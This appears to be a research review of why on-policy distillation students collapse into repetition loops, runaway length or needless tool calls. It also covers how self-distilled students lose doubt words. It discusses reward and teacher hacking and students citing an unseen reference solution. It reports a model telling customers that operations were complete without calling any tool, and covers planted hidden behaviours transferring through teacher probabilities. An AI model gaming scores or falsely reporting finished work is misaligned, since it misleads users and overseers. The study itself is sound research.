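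A teacher can reward loops it rarely writes because the same probabilities that would lead it to continue a loop also give the student's loop a high score. These scores are therefore consistent with how the teacher itself writes once a loop has begun. A developer can predict them by having the teacher continue bad student answers.

The score for a single token reflects how likely the teacher is to write it. If the teacher would almost certainly leave a loop at the next token, the token that continues the loop gets a low score. Over a longer stretch, though, the teacher can give each token a high score even if it would rarely write the whole text. Suppose it gives every token in a loop a probability of 0.99. When sampling, it would usually leave the loop within a few hundred tokens, but it would penalise a student that stayed for thousands of tokens by only 0.01 nats per token.

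The first token of a loop is a separate case, and the teacher may give it a low or high score. In one example from *Mismatch Matters*, the student wrote "ENGINEER" and a timestamp on line after line instead of solving a contest problem, an opening that a teacher would hardly expect. In another, the student correctly found a system's resonant frequency, then invented further subproblems in the format of the prompt and ended each with "I hope it is correct", 149 times. Another subproblem is a natural continuation of that format, so the teacher may have given even the first invented one a reasonable score.

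If the teacher assigns low probability to the start of a loop, immediate credit penalises that start and should make loops less frequent. High scores inside a loop can explain why training does little to get the student out, but they don't explain why the student would enter loops more often.

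## Is the student gaming the score, or is the training update at fault?

Cui and colleagues call their student's collapse reward hacking, on the grounds that the teacher scored loops highly and training reinforced whatever scored highly. But they trained with immediate credit, which compares only the possible next tokens after a single prefix and never compares a loop in one answer with an argument in another. A loop can therefore have a very high average score even if the updates don't, on average, push the student towards starting one.

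### Why a high average score is not a push

Once a loop has settled, there is hardly any push inside it either. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation*, derive how strongly one sampled token moves the student's raw scores, the numbers that software converts into next-token probabilities. Adding up the absolute changes gives:

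size of the update = 2 × |teacher advantage| × (1 − student's probability for the token)

Suppose the student copies the next token of a loop with probability 0.9999, and the teacher would copy it with probability 0.999. The size of that token's contribution to the update is then about 0.0000002. For an ordinary token to which the student gives a probability of 0.5 and the teacher 0.3, the size is 0.51. All 8,000 tokens of such a loop add up to about 0.0014, far less than that one ordinary token.

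Real runs show the same concentration. When Shao and colleagues distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the 10% of tokens on which the models disagreed most accounted for 75% of the total disagreement. In the training run in *Mismatch Matters*, the 1% of tokens with the most negative advantages contributed nearly half of the gradient.

Explaining the collapse therefore requires identifying either a prefix where training makes repeating or running on more probable than the alternatives, or a software feature that distorts the comparison between them. A third possibility is that lowering the probability of ordinary words after one prefix raises the probability of copying after another, because all prefixes share the student's parameters. None of these studies measures that effect.

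### Do loops feed on themselves?

Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying OPD*, saw three pairs of models collapse on mathematics:

| Student | Teacher |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | OpenThinker3-7B |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |

At first accuracy improved, and around half of the smaller student's training answers and just under a quarter of the larger one's reached the length limit. Then, within about 30 training steps, nearly all of both students' answers reached it. The share of highly repetitive answers, meaning those whose last 10,000 characters could be compressed more than tenfold, jumped from near zero to between 30% and 60%. Accuracy on a separate set of problems dropped at almost the same step.

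Luo and colleagues found that repeated tokens had larger advantages than other tokens throughout training, but were too rare at first to matter much. After the collapse, they made up about 30% of the text, and their average advantage was 4 to 9 times that of the rest. They propose a feedback loop in which favourable scores encourage repetition, and more repetition gives those scores a larger share of the next update.

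The ratio is hard to interpret because the average advantage at a prefix cannot be positive, and a penalty 4 times as large would discourage repetition. Luo and colleagues describe the signals on repeated tokens as large and positive. The signals can be positive on these tokens alone because the count includes the cases where the student stayed in a loop and leaves out the tokens it used to escape.

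A positive advantage of this kind would actually push the student toward repetition. Suppose that after three copies of a line, the student writes another with probability 0.90 and the teacher would with probability 0.99. The next copy then has an advantage of +0.10, and leaving the loop has an advantage of −2.30. Immediate credit makes the copy more probable. The average number of further copies before the student leaves the loop would rise from 9 before training to 99 once it matched the teacher.

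This requires the teacher to assign the next copy a higher probability than the student does. Consistent with this, Luo and colleagues report that both models' log-probabilities rose when the collapse began, and that the teacher's rose more. The controlled test in *Mismatch Matters* suggests that the push is strongest in the first few copies, since the two models almost agreed after sixteen.

So training with immediate credit can make loops longer even if they don't score higher on average than ordinary text, because the student would be learning to copy as confidently as its teacher. This does not explain why more loops begin.

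The feedback argument is weaker as a separate explanation. Luo and colleagues split the update into a part from prefixes inside repetitive stretches and a part from all other prefixes. The first part grows as loops spread, but it encourages repetition only when the teacher gives the next copy a higher probability than the student does. When the student's probability is higher, it discourages the loop. The timing in the three runs is consistent with the feedback account, but the researchers did not run a version in which only the scores of repeated tokens changed.

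### Dividing by length

Both groups' training formulas divide an answer's total loss by its number of tokens, so a penalty of 1 on one token contributes 0.01 in a 100-token answer and 0.000125 in an 8,000-token answer.

Dividing by answer length can distort the comparison between tokens at a prefix, because a token's weight then depends on how long the answer turns out to be. Suppose the student has written 99 tokens and is equally likely to stop or to go on for another 7,900, and both choices have an advantage of −1. If all tokens had equal weight, these penalties would cancel out on average, because adding a constant to every advantage at a prefix doesn't change the expected update. After the division, the penalty is 0.01 for stopping and 0.000125 for going on, so the update shifts probability towards going on. If both advantages were +1, it would favour stopping. Since most tokens receive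 penalties, the update should usually favour longer answers.

This argument rests on arithmetic, and none of these studies tests it by changing only the division. Dividing by length might help start a collapse, but it is unlikely to sustain one, because when 99% of answers reach the length limit, the software divides almost all of them by the same number.

Answers can grow longer even when the loss isn't averaged within each answer. In *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) averaged the loss over tokens instead, and their students' answers still grew until many reached the length limit.

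### Two ways to end an answer

Yang and colleagues trace that growth to mismatched stop tokens, as Zhang and colleagues did for a student taught by Qwen3-8B. Yang and colleagues' main experiment uses the same two models as the collapse reported by Cui and colleagues. Where answers ended, the student gave the teacher's preferred stop token a probability of about one in 100 billion. The whole run contained 12,800 answers, so the student had almost no chance of ever sampling that token.

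Here immediate credit does push the student to keep writing past the end of its answer. Suppose the student has finished a solution and writes its own end marker with probability 0.8. The teacher uses a different end marker, to which it gives probability 0.95, and gives only 0.001 to the student's. The student's marker then has an advantage of −6.7, although both models are likely to end the answer there. In the experiment, the probability of the student's marker fell from about 0.8 to nearly zero.

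The researchers compared four corrections:

| Correction | Did it prevent most of the growth in length? |
|---|---|
| The student's answer ends if it writes either marker | No |
| The teacher's probability for stopping moves to the student's marker | Yes |
| Both markers count as one action in the loss | Yes |
| The student may use only its own marker, and the teacher's stopping probability moves there too | Yes |

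The first correction fails because the teacher still penalises the marker that the student uses. The other three corrections change the score. If both markers count as one action, stopping in the example has an advantage of +0.17 instead of −6.7.

These results come close to the missing test for the Qwen3-4B pair, a run with matched stop tokens and no masking of truncated answers. They do not reproduce the original collapse exactly, because Yang and colleagues used a tenth of the learning rate, half as many answers and different problems, and tracked length rather than severe repetition. Even so, their uncorrected run failed and the corrected ones did not, with everything else the same, which is more direct support than any of the other explanations has.

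The problem affects the Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families as well as Qwen. Treating the stop tokens as one action also reduced the growth in length for students from these families, although the Llama student's answers remained much longer than its teacher's. The two Gemma models are configured with the same stop tokens but have learned to prefer different ones, so comparing their configuration files would not reveal the mismatch.

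A student that no longer stops also has more chances to fall into a loop. If it had a constant 1 in 5,000 chance of starting an inescapable loop at each token, 18% of its 1,000-token answers would end up in one, compared with 80% of its 8,000-token answers. This would supply the missing part of the copying argument, but none of the studies reports how often loops start per token.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the other proposed mechanisms all operate only after the student has failed to stop, but that isn't true of every loop. The untrained student that wrote "T 10" 2,043 times got stuck before it had offered any solution, when it didn't yet make sense to stop.

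#### What remains after the correction

In a longer experiment with K2-Horizon-7B, the student began with a reasonable probability for its teacher's preferred marker and learned to use it. But later in the 400-step run, its probability of stopping collapsed, and nearly all answers reached the length limit. The same thing happened more gradually when both markers counted as one action. Yang and colleagues leave the cause open. They also note that Luo and colleagues' runs lacked the kind of mismatch found in Qwen3.

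Immediate credit itself may contribute to the milder growth that remains early in corrected runs. It ignores the mismatch that will follow if the student goes on writing. Yang and colleagues prove that, compared with full future credit, the average push on the raw score for stopping is too small by:

student's probability of stopping × average later mismatch

The average counts the later mismatch as zero if the student stops. Suppose the student stops with probability 0.2, and the later mismatch is 5 nats if it continues. The average is then 4 nats, and the missing push is 0.8. Immediate credit therefore encourages stopping less than full credit would, though it doesn't necessarily discourage it. The difference shrinks as the student becomes more like its teacher, and also as the stopping probability approaches zero, so full credit would do little to correct a student that already almost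 never stops.

### Padding and stopping early

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to saying that the student games the score. In this account, the student dilutes the penalties on a poor solution by adding mildly penalised padding. The paper calls this "Endless Exploration" and reports it for a Qwen3-1.7B student and a Qwen3-4B teacher trained with reinforcement learning. Answers grew much longer and accuracy fell, while the average advantage kept rising.

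The reverse can also happen, where a student writes a safe opening such as "We are given the problem", then stops before the harder steps where penalties become likely. This happened late in training with Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student and a Qwen3-1.7B trained with reinforcement learning as the teacher. The average advantage was high again, but the answers were extremely short.

Both observations are evidence against mismatched stop tokens as a general explanation. In the padding case, the student and teacher were both finished Qwen3 models, which recognise the same stop tokens. In the other case, a base student learned from a finished model, so the usual Qwen3 mismatch would be expected to make answers run on.

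The gaming explanation is also incomplete. Wang and colleagues use immediate credit, so the token that begins the padding gets no credit for the good scores of the padding that follows. The average score will rise whenever mild tokens become more common, whatever the cause. Both longer and shorter answers can also improve the average, so the explanation doesn't predict which will occur in a given run.

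One remedy, capping each token's advantage so that no single penalty becomes extreme, provides some evidence about the cause. With the reinforcement-trained Qwen3-4B as the teacher and the base model as the student, capping shortened the answers and raised the average score over seven mathematics benchmarks from 26.7% to 28.1%. Padding can still dilute a capped penalty, though there is less penalty to dilute. The improvement is therefore better evidence for a few huge penalties, possibly including one on the student's stop token, than for a strategy of padding.

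### Good rankings without learning

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* attributes failed distillation to a poor match between teacher and student. Yet DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the teacher with which distillation failed, separated correct answers from incorrect ones at least as well as JustRL-1.5B, the teacher with which it succeeded.

The researchers suggest that the failure comes from the local shape of the objective. Late in training, the failing run had larger advantages than the successful run on tokens to which both models gave high probability, yet its total gradient stayed smaller. Updates from different positions may have pointed in different directions and partly cancelled out. The researchers say nobody has verified this, which would require comparing the directions of individual token updates. It would also explain only why a student fails to improve,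 since this student stagnated and did not fall into loops.

At first sight, the failing teacher's good ranking conflicts with the finding by Cui and colleagues that the teacher's ranking favoured repetitive answers. Different model pairs account for much of the difference:

| Study | Student | Teacher | Did scores favour correct answers? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking* | DeepSeek 1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | Yes | Improved |
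| *Rethinking* | DeepSeek 1.5B | DeepSeek 7B | Yes | No improvement |
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B | No clear sign; loops scored well | Collapsed |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B | Hardly | Early gains, then a plateau |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | No, they favoured wrong ones | Least improvement |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-1.7B after reinforcement learning | Not at first, but later | Most improvement |

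The DeepSeek student solved enough problems to make the comparison meaningful, but the Qwen base student solved almost none of the contest problems at first.

Wang and colleagues measured the average advantage of correct answers minus that of incorrect ones in runs with capped advantages. They argue that this difference predicts how well a student learns, but their evidence is inconsistent. They write that the strongest teacher's student stayed near 2% on AIME 2025, while their results table lists 13.5% for the same models with capping.

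A more basic problem with both rankings is that they compare whole answers, while immediate credit does not, so neither settles the matter. A teacher's scores could rank answers well simply because the two models agree more on easy problems, which the student also solves more often. Such scores would provide little information about what the student should write next.

### Does the collapse count as teacher hacking?

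*On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) defines teacher hacking, a form of reward hacking specific to distillation. It occurs when, as training continues, the student moves closer to the teacher but further from the ideal source of answers, which the teacher only imperfectly represents. It differs from ordinary overfitting because the student keeps getting closer to the teacher even on prompts it has not seen in training.

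To measure both distances, the researchers used a model with 3 billion parameters, the "oracle", as the ideal. They fine-tuned the teacher and the student on the oracle's answers, then distilled the teacher into the student for 50 passes over the training prompts, in summarisation, translation and instruction-following tasks. The teacher and student models had between 77 million and 800 million parameters.

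When the student trained on a fixed set of teacher-written answers, it first moved towards the oracle and then away from it, while still approaching the teacher. The movement away from the oracle disappeared when the teacher or the student wrote fresh answers throughout training. Tiapkin and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of fresh data, and they found that hacking became worse when a fixed set of the same size covered fewer prompts.

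This result doesn't rule out teacher hacking in the 2026 runs, even though on-policy distillation uses fresh student answers. The students in those runs wrote much longer answers, and some began as base models with different stop tokens from their teachers. Fresh samples can also have very little variety if a student writes the same phrase in answer after answer.

It is unclear whether the collapse meets the definition, because Tiapkin and colleagues measure distance over whole answers, while the 2026 studies mostly report averages per token. In Cui and colleagues' study, the student's answers grew from about 1,180 tokens to 8,160, so the average mismatch per token would have had to fall by roughly a factor of seven to keep the total from growing. The difference in truncation rates alone sets a minimum for the distance. At the start, 4.1% of the student's answers and 2.1% of the teacher's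 hit the length limit, which implies a reverse KL of at least 0.008 nats. When the student's figure reached 99.4%, the minimum rose to 3.8 nats. Nobody has reported the total distance, which could still have fallen because the student may have started hundreds of nats from the teacher.

The other half of the definition is uncertain too. No one has an oracle for these mathematics tasks, and accuracy is an imperfect substitute. Accuracy rose in the collapsed run of Cui and colleagues but fell in those of Luo and colleagues. It also depends on the grading program. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B scored 6.3% with one grader, and 24.3% after they changed the grader to recognise the model's answer format. That grader reads only the last 300 characters, so it can miss a correct answer followed by a long loop.

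Lower accuracy and closer agreement with the teacher would not together prove that a student had gamed the score. *Rethinking* trained JustRL-1.5B, a model improved by reinforcement learning, with its own earlier version as the teacher. The student simply became more like this weaker model and lost almost exactly the accuracy it had gained. Training with a 7-billion-parameter teacher that scored slightly higher than the student lowered the student's accuracy to about the same level.

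*Mismatch Matters* uses "student-induced teacher hacking" more loosely, for a student that writes text on which the teacher will agree with it. That describes the loops well but doesn't explain why they spread. The broader term, reward hacking, fits the outcome in the runs of Luo and colleagues, where the average advantage jumped as accuracy fell, but it is unproven as an explanation of the cause. For Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the best-supported cause is a training signal that penalizes the student for stopping in its own way, probably made worse by a teacher that is very good at continuing loops.

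### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would repeat the Qwen3-4B run with the original settings and change one thing at a time. It would separately measure how often ordinary text turns into a loop, how long loops last, and the probability the student assigns to stopping after a finished solution, because total repetition combines all three.

| Change to the run | What would follow if the explanation is right |
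|---|---|
| Count both stop tokens as one action | If stop tokens are to blame, the student keeps stopping and fewer answers reach a loop |
| Give every token equal weight, whatever the length of its answer | If dividing by length is to blame, answers stop growing |
| Set the advantage to zero from the second copy onwards | If the student is learning to copy more confidently, loops stay short but begin as often |
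| With equal token weights, subtract the same large number from every advantage inside loops | If loops spread because their scores are high, they stop spreading |

The last change tests the gaming explanation most directly because it would move loops from the top of the teacher's ranking to the bottom. The subtraction is the same for every token the student might write at a given prefix, so it would not change the average update, though it would add noise that more samples could reduce. If the student still produced loops more and more often, their high scores could not be the reason.

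## Does the effect reach behaviours other than repetition?

Needless tool calls are the best-documented case apart from loops, padding and premature stopping. A tool call is formatted text that makes the surrounding software run a function, such as looking up a fare or changing a booking. In *When Top-K Misses the Decision*, Shen, Chen and Mao (2026) distilled a student that called tools in 14.2% of the cases where it should simply have answered. A reference model fine-tuned on written examples did so in 4.9%.

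### The tool-call experiment

The student and its two teachers started from the same model, Qwen3.5-9B. One teacher was trained on examples that end in a tool call, the other on examples that end in a direct answer. During distillation, a label sent each prompt to the matching teacher, but the student's input did not include the label. The student generated 80% of the answers used in training, and the rest came from the dataset.

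Many of the needless calls were premature. In one test case, a customer wanted to add a checked bag and believed the free allowance covered it. The student should have explained the allowance and asked for confirmation, but it immediately called the tool that updates the baggage. In longer conversations, the student made at least three calls in a row in 15.1% of turns, compared with 5.1% for the reference model.

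The student also got better at making the calls that were needed. It made 91.5% of them, against 75.5% for the reference model, and it more often chose correctly between calling and answering (88.6% against 85.3%). The reference model had a different objective and training schedule, so the gap between 14.2% and 4.9% doesn't isolate the effect of distillation. The student's starting rate of 7.2% is a better baseline, and distillation roughly doubled it.

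### How the penalty disappears

The training loss differed from the one Cui and colleagues used in their repetition experiments. At each position, the software took the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and rescaled each model's probabilities for those tokens to add up to 1. It then compared the two distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each is from their average.

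A special marker token opens a tool call. On 500 prompts that needed a direct answer, the teacher's top 32 tokens held 99.99% of its probability, but they included the marker only 0.4% of the time. The teacher gave the marker an average probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁸. An invented example shows what happens when the student considers it much more likely:

| First token | Teacher | Student | Teacher, rescaled | Student, rescaled |
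|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 60% | 42% | 60% | 60% |
| "Your" | 40% | 28% | 40% | 40% |
| Tool-call marker | almost 0% | 30% | left out | left out |

After rescaling, the two models' probabilities are identical and the loss is zero, even though this student would make a needless call 30% of the time. If the software had scored the token the student wrote, the marker's teacher advantage would have been about −15.

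On prompts that needed a tool, the other teacher always ranked the marker first, so training raised the marker's probability. Training almost never lowered it on prompts that didn't need a tool, and the student uses the same parameters to answer both kinds of prompt.

This is nearly the opposite of the problem with loops, because the teacher's score for starting a needless call was extremely low, but the software discarded that score.

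### Correcting one position or all of them

To test this explanation, Shen and colleagues added the marker back to the comparison, with its true teacher probability, on prompts that needed a direct answer. One version did this only at the first position of the answer and another at every position:

| Marker restored | Needless call at the start | Needless call later | Total needless calls | Needed calls made |
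|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 13.4% | 0.8% | 14.2% | 91.5% |
| First position | 3.1% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 91.5% |
| Every position | 3.1% | 0.7% | 3.7% | 79.1% |

When only the first position was corrected, the student learned not to open with a call, but it often made one after some ordinary text, at a position where the marker was again missing from the teacher's list. Correcting every position stopped this.

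The full correction also made the student miss more of the calls it needed to make, even though the training on those prompts hadn't changed. In a test of longer conversations, the share of tasks completed without error fell from 7.0% to 3.4%. The researchers therefore treat the correction as a way to diagnose the problem and don't recommend it as a training method. A milder version, which added the student's 32 most likely tokens to the comparison, reduced needless calls to 7.4% while the student still made 87.0% of the needed ones.

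Two controls support the diagnosis. Adding a different token that the teacher considered about equally unlikely left needless calls at 13.3%, and applying an equally strong push to a different token gave 11.7%. All of these figures are averages over three training runs. The missing penalty on this one token is therefore a cause of the drift, but nobody trained a student on the full vocabulary to see how many needless calls would remain.

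### Did the teachers make needless calls?

For the Qwen teachers, the only figure is the tiny probability that the direct-answer teacher gave to opening with a call. A second experiment with Llama-3.1-8B measured both teachers over complete answers:

| Share of needless calls | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-answer teacher | – | 0% |
| Tool-call teacher | – | 100% |
| Fine-tuned reference model | 4.9% | 10.3% |
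| Student before distillation | 7.2% | 59.7% |
| Student after distillation | 14.2% | 28.8% |

So one of the teachers did make needless calls: the Llama tool-call teacher made them every time, because it had learned only to call tools. But the other teacher, which never made a needless call, scored all the prompts that needed a direct answer. Because only one teacher scored each prompt, the result also differs from the geometric-mean result, in which a student prefers an option that neither of its teachers favours.

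The Llama student moved towards the relevant teacher, halving its rate of needless calls. The Qwen student became less like the teacher that scored it, which almost never opened with a call. But this happened because part of the score was missing, so it isn't evidence that a teacher rewards behaviour it rarely shows.

### Teachers that have seen the answer

In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student with extra information in its prompt, such as the correct solution. Researchers call this privileged information because the student won't have it when people use the model. The method needs no larger model, and *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reports that more than 200 works have built on it.

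Seeing the solution changes how a model writes. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, gave a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 100 mathematics problems that it could solve only some of the time. They counted ten words that express doubt or reconsideration, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check":

| What the model saw | Correct | Average length (tokens) | Doubt words per answer |
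|---|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The problem and the final write-up of a solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| The problem and a full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Some of this drop comes from shorter answers, but doubt words also fell from about 14 to 5 per 1,000 tokens. A model given the solution has little reason to write "wait", so as a teacher it gives the word a low score. The student may need to write "wait" because it isn't given the solution.

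Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, observed this directly in the scores. They had a Qwen3-8B teacher score the same answers from a Qwen3-1.7B student with and without the solution in the teacher's prompt. With the solution, the word "but" at one point had a teacher advantage of −12.70, meaning the teacher gave it a probability about 330,000 times lower than the student did. "Maybe" received −1.64 in the same answer, which reached the correct result. Without the solution, such words tended to have positive advantages.

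These are selected examples, but students trained on the two kinds of scores differed in the same way:

| Qwen3-1.7B student | Doubt words as a share of tokens | Average accuracy on three contests |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 1.080% | 37.2% |
| Teacher without the solution | 1.074% | 39.2% |
| Teacher with the solution | 0.850% | 35.0% |

Both runs used the same student and the same teacher model, so the solution in the teacher's prompt explains the difference. When the student was its own teacher and saw the full solution in that role, accuracy fell further, to 30.8%. Accuracy fell mainly when the models could write very long answers. At limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, self-distilled models often did as well as they had before distillation, or better.

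Kim and colleagues have some evidence that the loss of doubt words contributed to the loss of accuracy, though Kaur and colleagues don't claim that it was the cause. In Kim and colleagues' runs, which used reverse KL, self-distillation with the full solution lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy on AIME 2024 by about 40%. They then trained the same model by ordinary reinforcement learning but penalised every doubt word, even in correct answers. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than under self-distillation.

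Doubt words are not always useful. Self-distillation made answers shorter and more accurate on chemistry questions of only six types. Kim and colleagues suggest that doubt matters more when a model faces unfamiliar problems.

In all these cases the student became more like its teacher, which rarely expresses doubt when it has seen the solution but does so constantly when it hasn't. How often the teacher shows a confident style therefore depends on its prompt, and a developer who tested it without the solution would misjudge which style it scores highly during distillation.

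### Appeals to a solution the student cannot see

Some students write as if they had been given the solution. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) quotes a self-distilled model that finished a calculation and then wrote that "the reference solution says" otherwise, although its prompt contained no such solution. Mentions of a nonexistent solution became more frequent over 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined.

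The same paper proves that a student cannot fully match a teacher of this kind. Suppose a problem has two equally good solutions. A teacher that has seen the first continues with "factor" 90% of the time and "expand" 10% of the time, and a teacher that has seen the second does the reverse. The student doesn't know which solution the teacher has, so under forward KL its best choice is the average, 50% for each. This leaves a mismatch of 0.37 nats whichever solution the teacher saw. In general:

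average mismatch with the informed teacher = mismatch with the average over possible solutions + information the solution gives about the next token

Training can reduce only the first term. Under reverse KL, the best student would be a geometric mean instead of an arithmetic one, but some mismatch would remain. In the experiments, the mismatch stopped falling after a few steps, whereas it kept falling with an ordinary teacher. The researchers argue that later updates mostly follow the details of individual solutions, so the student learns to guess those details from the problem. This explains the persistent mismatch better than it explains the phrase "reference solution", which may simply be likely for any model whose prompt contains such a solution.

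Where researchers have counted, students rarely refer to information they were not given. In *Is More Privileged Information Better?* (2026), self-distilled students referred to an unavailable solution, answer key or hint in 3.0% of answers to training problems and 2.2% of answers to new ones. The rates were 0.5% and 0.4% with a method that gave the teacher the structure of the problem-solving instead of a full solution. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found no increase in such references during training in a student tested on customer-service tasks.

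Falsely reporting finished work is a related failure that would matter more in practice. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that was given a record of how another agent had handled a customer's request, including that agent's reasoning. The model often told the customer that the operation was complete, quoting order details from the record, without calling any tool. When the record left out the reasoning, this happened in only 0.7% of cases. As a teacher, such a model could give high scores to false reports. But these results describe the model with the record, not a student trained on its scores.

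### Sycophancy, deception, refusals and test-gaming

A deliberately altered teacher can pass on hidden behaviour through its token probabilities. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found this with a planted preference for an animal, and *Beyond Owls* (2026) found it with a covertly learned task. These teachers already had the behaviour because of the alteration, unlike the repetition loops, which nobody planted.

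I found no direct test of accidental amplification for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), deception, unnecessary refusals or test-gaming (passing a test without doing the task it is meant to check). Such a test would compare how often the teacher shows the behaviour with how often the student shows it before and after training. One may exist, since the field is growing quickly, but the survey by Song and Zheng has no chapter on these kinds of behaviour.

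The nearest results concern safety training, and they suggest ordinary imitation. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) used a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher whose developers had built safety into its earliest training. A student of the same size came closer to matching the teacher's resistance to attacks when trained by on-policy distillation than when trained on text the teacher had written. *Imprinting* (2026) shows that bad dispositions can transfer too. Students that learned from the answers of a teacher trained to accept harm were less inclined to avoid harm, and further safety training didn't remove the difference. Because these students learned from the teacher's text, the experiment doesn't test the use of its log-probabilities as a reward.

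*PolicyAlign* (2026) uses reverse KL to teach safety from a teacher given a written safety policy. It argues that reverse KL keeps the student away from answers that violate the policy. But if the student is halfway through a harmful answer, the teacher may assign the next token a fairly high probability, as it does inside a repetition loop.

The missing measurement would be straightforward:

| Behaviour | Prompts | What to count |
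|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The user states a false belief | Answers that agree |
| Deception | A task that the model cannot complete | Answers that report success |
| Unnecessary refusals | Harmless requests that sound dangerous | Refusals |
| Test-gaming | Programming tasks with some hidden tests | Programs that pass only the visible tests |

For each behaviour, researchers would need the teacher's rate and the student's rates before and after distillation. Cui and colleagues report all three for severe repetition. Researchers would also need to measure how often the teacher continues the behaviour after reading the beginning of a bad student answer, to see whether the same conditions exist as for loops.

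If a teacher rarely starts to flatter but usually continues once it has started, immediate credit should make flattery less common, as with loops, unless something hides the penalty on the opening. The tool-call experiment shows that using a list of the teacher's 32 most likely tokens can hide this penalty, and a refusal may also depend on one or two early tokens. The test should therefore include both a run with such a list and a run that scores every token the student writes.

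Measuring rare behaviour also takes many answers. If a teacher shows no flattery in 3,000 independent answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1%.

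## Can the student learn anything it could not already do?

The students that learned to loop or to make needless tool calls had occasionally done both before distillation. Students may likewise be able to learn only those useful abilities they already show occasionally. Basic on-policy distillation scores only the tokens the student writes, so the teacher never scores a good idea that the student doesn't try.

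### Tokens the student hardly ever writes

Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher gives the token "symmetry" a probability q, and the student gives it a much smaller probability p. If the student does write the token, its teacher advantage is log(q/p), which grows without limit as p shrinks. But the student writes it only a fraction p of the time, so its average contribution to the update is:

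p × log(q/p)

This product goes to zero as p goes to zero. If we write p as e^(−x), the product becomes (x + log q) × e^(−x), and the exponential shrinks much faster than x grows.

Scoring the full vocabulary removes the element of luck but not the small weight. Piskorz and colleagues derive how strongly each direction of KL pushes up a token's raw score when the software compares all tokens:

- Reverse KL: p × [log(q/p) + the reverse KL at this prefix]
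- Forward KL: q − p

In the table below, the teacher divides its probability evenly between "symmetry" and one other token:

| Student's probability for "symmetry" | Advantage if the student writes it | Chance that it appears in four samples | Average push, reverse KL | Average push, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1.6 | 34% | 0.198 | 0.40 |
| 1% | +3.9 | 3.9% | 0.045 | 0.49 |
| 0.02% | +7.8 | 0.08% | 0.0017 | 0.50 |

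The more the student neglects the token, the less reverse KL does about it, while forward KL pushes almost as hard as it can.

Piskorz and colleagues also saw this difference in the language a student used. They told a teacher to reason in Spanish and distilled it into a student that normally answered in English. With reverse KL on the student's own text, the student mostly kept to English. With forward KL, or with text written by the teacher, it switched to Spanish almost completely. The researchers suggest that English continuations were still plausible under the teacher after an English prefix, so the student could match the teacher without ever producing Spanish.

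### How much do neglected tokens matter?

*Mismatch Matters* examined a Qwen3-8B teacher and a Qwen3-1.7B-Base student, looking for positions outside loops where the teacher's most likely token was not among the student's top 16. Only 1.32% of positions qualified. The student's median probability for the teacher's token there was 0.000204, so it would need about 4,900 samples from the same prefix, on average, to produce that token once. Training used four rollouts per prompt, and even if all four had reached the same prefix, the chance of seeing the token would have been below 1% at 95.5% of these positions.

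The researchers then trained a student only at the 20% of positions where it covered the teacher's 16 most likely tokens worst. They taught it the teacher's probabilities for those tokens directly, whether or not it had written them. Average accuracy on nine mathematics benchmarks rose from 6.87% to 18.32%. Ordinary on-policy distillation left accuracy unchanged.

Some of this gain may come from learning to stop rather than from getting better at mathematics. The teacher's stop token differs from the student's, and is the kind of token this student rarely produces. Answers averaged 13,900 tokens with the new method and 22,400 with ordinary distillation. The new method also left out the ordinary update, which had made this student loop more often.

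Neglected tokens seem to matter less when the two models are already close. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* trained the DeepSeek student with JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, using only tokens among the 16 most likely for both models. This worked about as well as using all of the student's top 16, while using only tokens that appeared in one list but not the other worked less well. But these runs used reverse KL, which gives neglected tokens little weight even when the software includes them, so the runs are a weak test of what a student could learn from such tokens.

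### Counting the problems a student can solve

If training only makes existing behaviour more probable, the student should solve problems more reliably but not solve any that it couldn't solve before. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. A student that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of 92%. When k equals the total number of attempts, pass@k averaged over all problems is the student's coverage, the share of problems it solved at least once.

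Cui and colleagues measured this for the two students that improved, which were taught by JustRL-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview. Each model made 256 attempts at each of the 90 AIME problems and 1,024 at each AMC 2023 problem. The trained students were clearly ahead when k was small, but their lead shrank as k grew and disappeared at the largest values. Success rates rose on 90.6% of the problems that the untrained student could solve when JustRL was the teacher, and on 84.4% when DeepScaleR was. The average gains on those problems were 22.6 and 14.7 percentage points, respectively.

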